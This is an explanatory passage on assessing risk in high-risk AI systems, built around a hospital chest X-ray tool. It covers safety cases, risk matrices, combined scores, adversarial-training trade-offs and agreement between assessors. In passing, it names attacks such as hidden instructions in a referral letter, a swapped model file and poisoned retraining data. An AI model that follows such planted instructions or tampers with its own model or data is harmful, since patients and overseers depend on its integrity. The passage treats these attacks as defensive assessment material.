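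Past incidents are also a poor guide to how likely an attack is. Unlike a failure caused by wear in a detector, an attack can be timed for the best moment, and a newly published technique can make a rare attack common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that security controls may become less effective as new attack methods emerge. Censinet, a company that sells risk software to hospitals, quotes the same guidance as ruling out estimates of an incident's likelihood from historical data or modelling.

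One response is to leave out likelihood. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, summarises FDA advice that manufacturers without data on the probability of harm should assume the worst case, or treat the probability as 1. This assumption puts the attacks with the worst consequences at the top of the list. The drawback is that an attack requiring a state's resources ranks the same as one anyone could carry out, if both would do the same damage.

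FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) keeps the two separate by considering how likely a weakness is to be exploited, how exploitation would affect the device and how badly patients would be harmed. The 2026 guidance adds that a device with a small software risk can have a large cybersecurity risk, and the reverse, so a good result on one is no evidence about the other. The EU's draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, also avoids frequencies, but does so by setting criteria for whether a measure achieves a goal related to a particular vulnerability.

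### Judging security without a known attack rate

An assessor can rank attacks by the skill they require and the number of people in a position to try them. At the hospital, hidden instructions in a referral letter would rank above altered pixels in the image feed, because altering the pixels requires network access. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) turns this kind of ranking into a fixed procedure. An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 using files that anyone can inspect, and missing evidence counts as 0. A program then calculates how feasible each technique in the ATLAS catalogue is, also from 0 to 3, and records the impact separately. The calculation assumes that the attacker already has the necessary access and can keep trying.

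Huang and colleagues stress that feasibility is not a probability. A ranking can help the hospital decide which weakness to fix first, but not whether to accept the remaining risk. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose an overall confidence level, from basic to high, that could inform that decision. Their framework is still conceptual, and they leave validating it to future work.

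If experts give their estimates as ranges, assessors can still calculate a total while showing the uncertainty. Suppose security specialists think that someone will replace the model file between once in 50 years and once in two years, and that staff would take four weeks to notice. Each attack would be expected to cause about 4.4 harms, or between 0.09 and 2.2 a year. Adding the 3.6 expected from other causes gives a total of between 3.7 and 5.8 a year, so the tool meets the hospital's limit of 4 at the low end of the range but exceeds it at the high end.

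More discussion of the attack rate probably won't resolve this, but a better control might. If the hospital compared the model file with a trusted copy every day and restored it immediately if they differed, an attack would cause about 0.16 expected harms, and the yearly total would stay below 3.7 across the whole range of attack rates. The hospital could then decide without knowing the attack rate. But people often give ranges that are too narrow, so the assessor should also try values beyond both ends. The daily check also covers only this attack. It would miss an intruder who raised the flagging threshold, because that would leave the model file unchanged.

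A structured safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, links a claim about the whole system to narrower claims, and each of those to evidence. Part of one for the X-ray tool might read:

- **Claim:** the tool is acceptably safe for chest X-rays of adults at this hospital.
  - Missed findings cause at most 3 expected serious harms a year. The evidence is the detection rate on fixed-machine scans and the recorded waiting times for portable ones. The claim assumes that 5% of misses cause serious harm.
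  - Staff would discover a replaced model file within a day. The evidence is a log of daily checks and a drill in which testers swapped the file without warning.
  - Nobody uses the tool on children. The evidence is a test in which the software rejected their scans.

A reviewer then looks for ways a claim could be false even though its evidence is sound. For example, the daily check might run on the same server as the model, so an intruder who took over the server could fake the log.

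People who write a safety argument usually want its top claim to be true, which can lead them to overlook hazards. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

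For the X-ray tool, a safety argument is still the best of these methods for the final decision, because it can include expected harms where there are data, and rankings where there are none. But someone who doesn't benefit from approval should try to refute the argument.

### What a combined score hides

Suppose an assessor scores the tool out of 100 on each target and gives it 90 for training data, 90 for robustness and 20 for security. The average is 67, the same as for a tool that scored 67 on all three, and both would pass with a pass mark of 60. But a security score of 20 might mean that almost anyone on the hospital's network could replace the model file, in which case the other two scores might no longer apply to the installed model.

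NIST's pilot programme for testing AI applications avoided some of this problem. It combined the results of three kinds of test into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 in tests with fixed prompts, 3.39 when people attacked it and 2.80 in ordinary use. Its overall score was 6.30, the highest of the three, whereas their average would have been 4.16. However, the 6.30 was itself an average of five scores, the worst of which was 9.00.

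Using only the worst result can also hide improvements. Huang and colleagues calculated what would happen if five open-source projects strengthened the same set of up to eight controls. Each project's total score over 54 attack techniques would fall by 7% to 18%, but the score of its worst technique would stay the same. A manager who saw only the worst score would think the work had achieved nothing, even though the total suggests that security had improved.

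The rule for combining controls also changed the results. Under a strict rule, in which the weakest control determines how well a defence works, every technique in every project received the highest feasibility rating before and after the improvements, so the rating was useless for comparing projects. Under a permissive rule, in which one strong control can make up for weak ones, the sums fell by 10% to 23%. An assessor should therefore choose the rule before seeing the scores, as with any acceptance criterion. It is safer still to set a minimum for each target and report the three results side by side.

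### The dispute over risk matrices

A risk matrix sorts each risk by probability and impact, usually on scales with a few levels. AESIA demonstrates one with three levels of probability and five of impact, which are multiplied to give a score of at most 15. Its example is a system that recommends employees for promotion. The training data have no access controls, so AESIA rates the disclosure of personal data as very likely (3) and its impact as high (4), for a score of 12. The company has decided to accept no risk that scores above 4. After it introduces access controls, the score falls to 4, so the company may accept the remaining risk.

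If the impact of a disclosure is still 4, the probability must have fallen from "very likely" to "unlikely". That is a large reduction to attribute to one control, and the matrix doesn't require any evidence for it.

Critics also object to multiplying the levels, because they are only ranks, and probability level 2 doesn't mean twice the probability of level 1. Suppose the lowest of three probability levels means up to a 1% chance a year and the highest means more than 10%, while impact level 2 means three people hurt and level 5 means 100. A 12% chance of hurting three people scores 3 × 2 = 6, and a 1% chance of hurting 100 scores 1 × 5 = 5. The second risk has the lower score but almost three times as many expected injuries a year (1 instead of 0.36). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can produce worse decisions than choosing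 at random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

The levels are also coarse. Serious harm from the X-ray tool is very likely whether 3, 6 or 9 harms are expected a year. The score would therefore stay the same when expected harms rise from 6 to 9 at the new hospital or fall to 3 under the reading rule. A provider can also lower its scores by dividing a risk into parts. Disclosure by staff, by hackers and through lost laptops might each score 4 and pass, even if disclosure as a whole would score 12.

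The argument for using a matrix is that it is quick, needs no data and gets people from different departments to discuss the same list of risks. AESIA acknowledges that scoring is qualitative and subjective, and asks for consistent use of a conceptual scale rather than numerical accuracy. For a risk such as discrimination, where nobody can count expected harms convincingly, a rough scale may be better than a precise but made-up number.

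This is a good reason to use a matrix to decide which risks to examine first, but a much weaker reason to use one to accept a risk, as AESIA's threshold does. An assessor who must use a matrix should define each level with a frequency or a number of people, and record the underlying estimate next to the score.

### When one improvement weakens another

Article 9 requires providers to consider how measures for different requirements affect each other. The best-studied example is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model throughout training so that it learns to resist.

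In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. A network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly but failed on nearly all attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%. This loss of accuracy has since shrunk. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under a different set of attacks, using synthetic training images and much more computing power.

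An average can hide which classes lose the most accuracy from adversarial training. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), by Han Xu and colleagues, reports on an adversarially trained network that classified 93% of cars correctly but only 65% of cats. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. The training set contained as many cats as cars, and ordinary training didn't produce such a large gap.

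Adversarial training can also expose the training data. In 2019, Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found that it increased the advantage of membership inference over guessing by up to 4.5 times. Teaching the model to give stable answers around each training image can make those images easier to tell apart from ones the model has never seen.

These experiments used photographs, so an assessor has to measure the effects again on X-rays. If adversarial training lowered the X-ray tool's detection rate from 91% to 89%, the tool would miss 40 more findings a year and, without the reading rule, cause 2 more expected harms. The training would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least that many harms from altered scans, which seems unlikely because anyone who can alter a scan can probably delete it.

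Retraining to correct for distribution shift can also conflict with security, because it gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data. An attacker might even cause the drift alarm that leads to the retraining. Checking the new data first takes time, but the delay may do little harm. If retraining would reduce misses on portable scans from 120 to 80 a year, a month's delay would mean about three extra misses, or 0.17 expected harms. Most hospitals could reasonably accept that risk so that radiologists can check the labels.

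### What reopens an assessment

An assessment applies to a particular version of a system in a particular setting. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, list model updates, data drift and changes in deployment as reasons to reassess. AESIA's guide adds that providers should put any new risk they discover after the sale through the same steps as the original ones. For the X-ray tool, a plan might look like this:

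| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The share of portable scans rises | The expected misses and harms |
| A drift alarm has no known cause | Labels on recent scans, and signs of tampering, before any retraining |
| The provider changes the model or threshold | Detection rates, noise tests and attack tests |
| The hospital wants to use the tool on children | The whole chain, starting with new hazards and new test data |
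| Researchers publish a new attack | The threat model and attack tests, even though the tool is the same |
| A patient suffers serious harm, or nearly does | The cause, and whether the risk file included that scenario |

A safety argument can save work when a system changes, because it shows which claims depend on which evidence. If the provider changes only the threshold, the detection tests are out of date, but the records of where the training scans came from are still valid.

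CEN-CENELEC's draft takes its definition of a serious incident from the AI Act. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Every such incident needs an investigation, but one incident doesn't prove the estimate wrong. If the hospital's estimate of 3 serious harms a year is right, it will have at least one in 95% of years and seven or more in only about 3%, so seven or more would be a strong reason to distrust the estimate. Near misses matter because they can reveal a problem before that many patients are injured. If the tool fails to flag a scan showing a collapsed lung and a radiologist catches it in time, the miss is as informative about the tool as one that led to an injury.

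### Published assessments of whole systems

Other industries have long checked how components work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to integration failures, including control software that Boeing deployed without adequate review and pilots who were not trained to counter its errors.

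Davis and colleagues looked for AI audits that examine more than the model. They screened 4,259 documents from searches in November 2024 and found 58 that qualified, about a third of them on healthcare. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did often failed to explain the auditor's position or qualifications. Many also presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. One claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the models' performance.

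Spain has run one of the larger public pilots. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) describes a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies try out their systems before selling them. Twelve high-risk systems from six sectors, including healthcare products, biometrics and employment, went through simulations of the official conformity assessment. The tests covered robustness, demographic bias, error rates, risk management and human oversight. The project produced sixteen guides, one of which contains the risk matrix above. AESIA's announcement doesn't report how many of the twelve systems would have passed or which problems the tests found, so other assessors can copy the procedure but can't tell how well it works.

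Buscemi and colleagues give more detail on a single case. They broke the AI Act's duties down into 66 checks and applied many of them to a system that Scania, a Swedish truck maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with synthetic attacks. Others describe plans, such as falling back on simple rules if the model fails, or retraining or reviewing the model if the pattern of network traffic changes, for example after a software update. The case study doesn't include detection rates or a verdict on the residual risk.

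### Whether assessors agree with one another

If two competent assessors would reach different verdicts on the same evidence, the verdict depends partly on whom the provider hires. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists inconsistent documentation and a lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI. There are few direct measurements of agreement between assessors.

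Huang and colleagues had two assessors independently score 15 security controls in each of two open-source projects. The assessors gave the same score on 18 of the 30 items (60%) and were within one level of each other on 29 (97%). The second figure overstates their agreement, because two people choosing at random on a four-level scale would be that close 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.41 for exact agreement and 0.73 when larger disagreements counted more heavily.

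The assessors disagreed most over whether one project scanned its code for vulnerabilities, with one scoring it 0 out of 3 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues explain that such disputes arose where documents described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. They settled unclear cases by keeping the lower score.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, reports much closer agreement. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats, and pairs of them agreed on a threat's severity band 92% of the time. Each person practised on two examples and then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned the answers into a band. This procedure probably improved agreement, but the 92% isn't corrected for chance and would be less impressive if most of the threats belonged in one band.

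Both studies measured whether people apply a scoring guide in the same way. They didn't test whether the scores were right, or whether assessors would agree on accepting a whole system. The hospital could easily test that agreement by giving two assessors the same file on the X-ray tool and asking each for the expected harms, the weakest assumption and a decision. If one assumed a 2% chance that a miss causes harm and the other assumed 15%, they would disagree about the tool even if they both accepted every test result.
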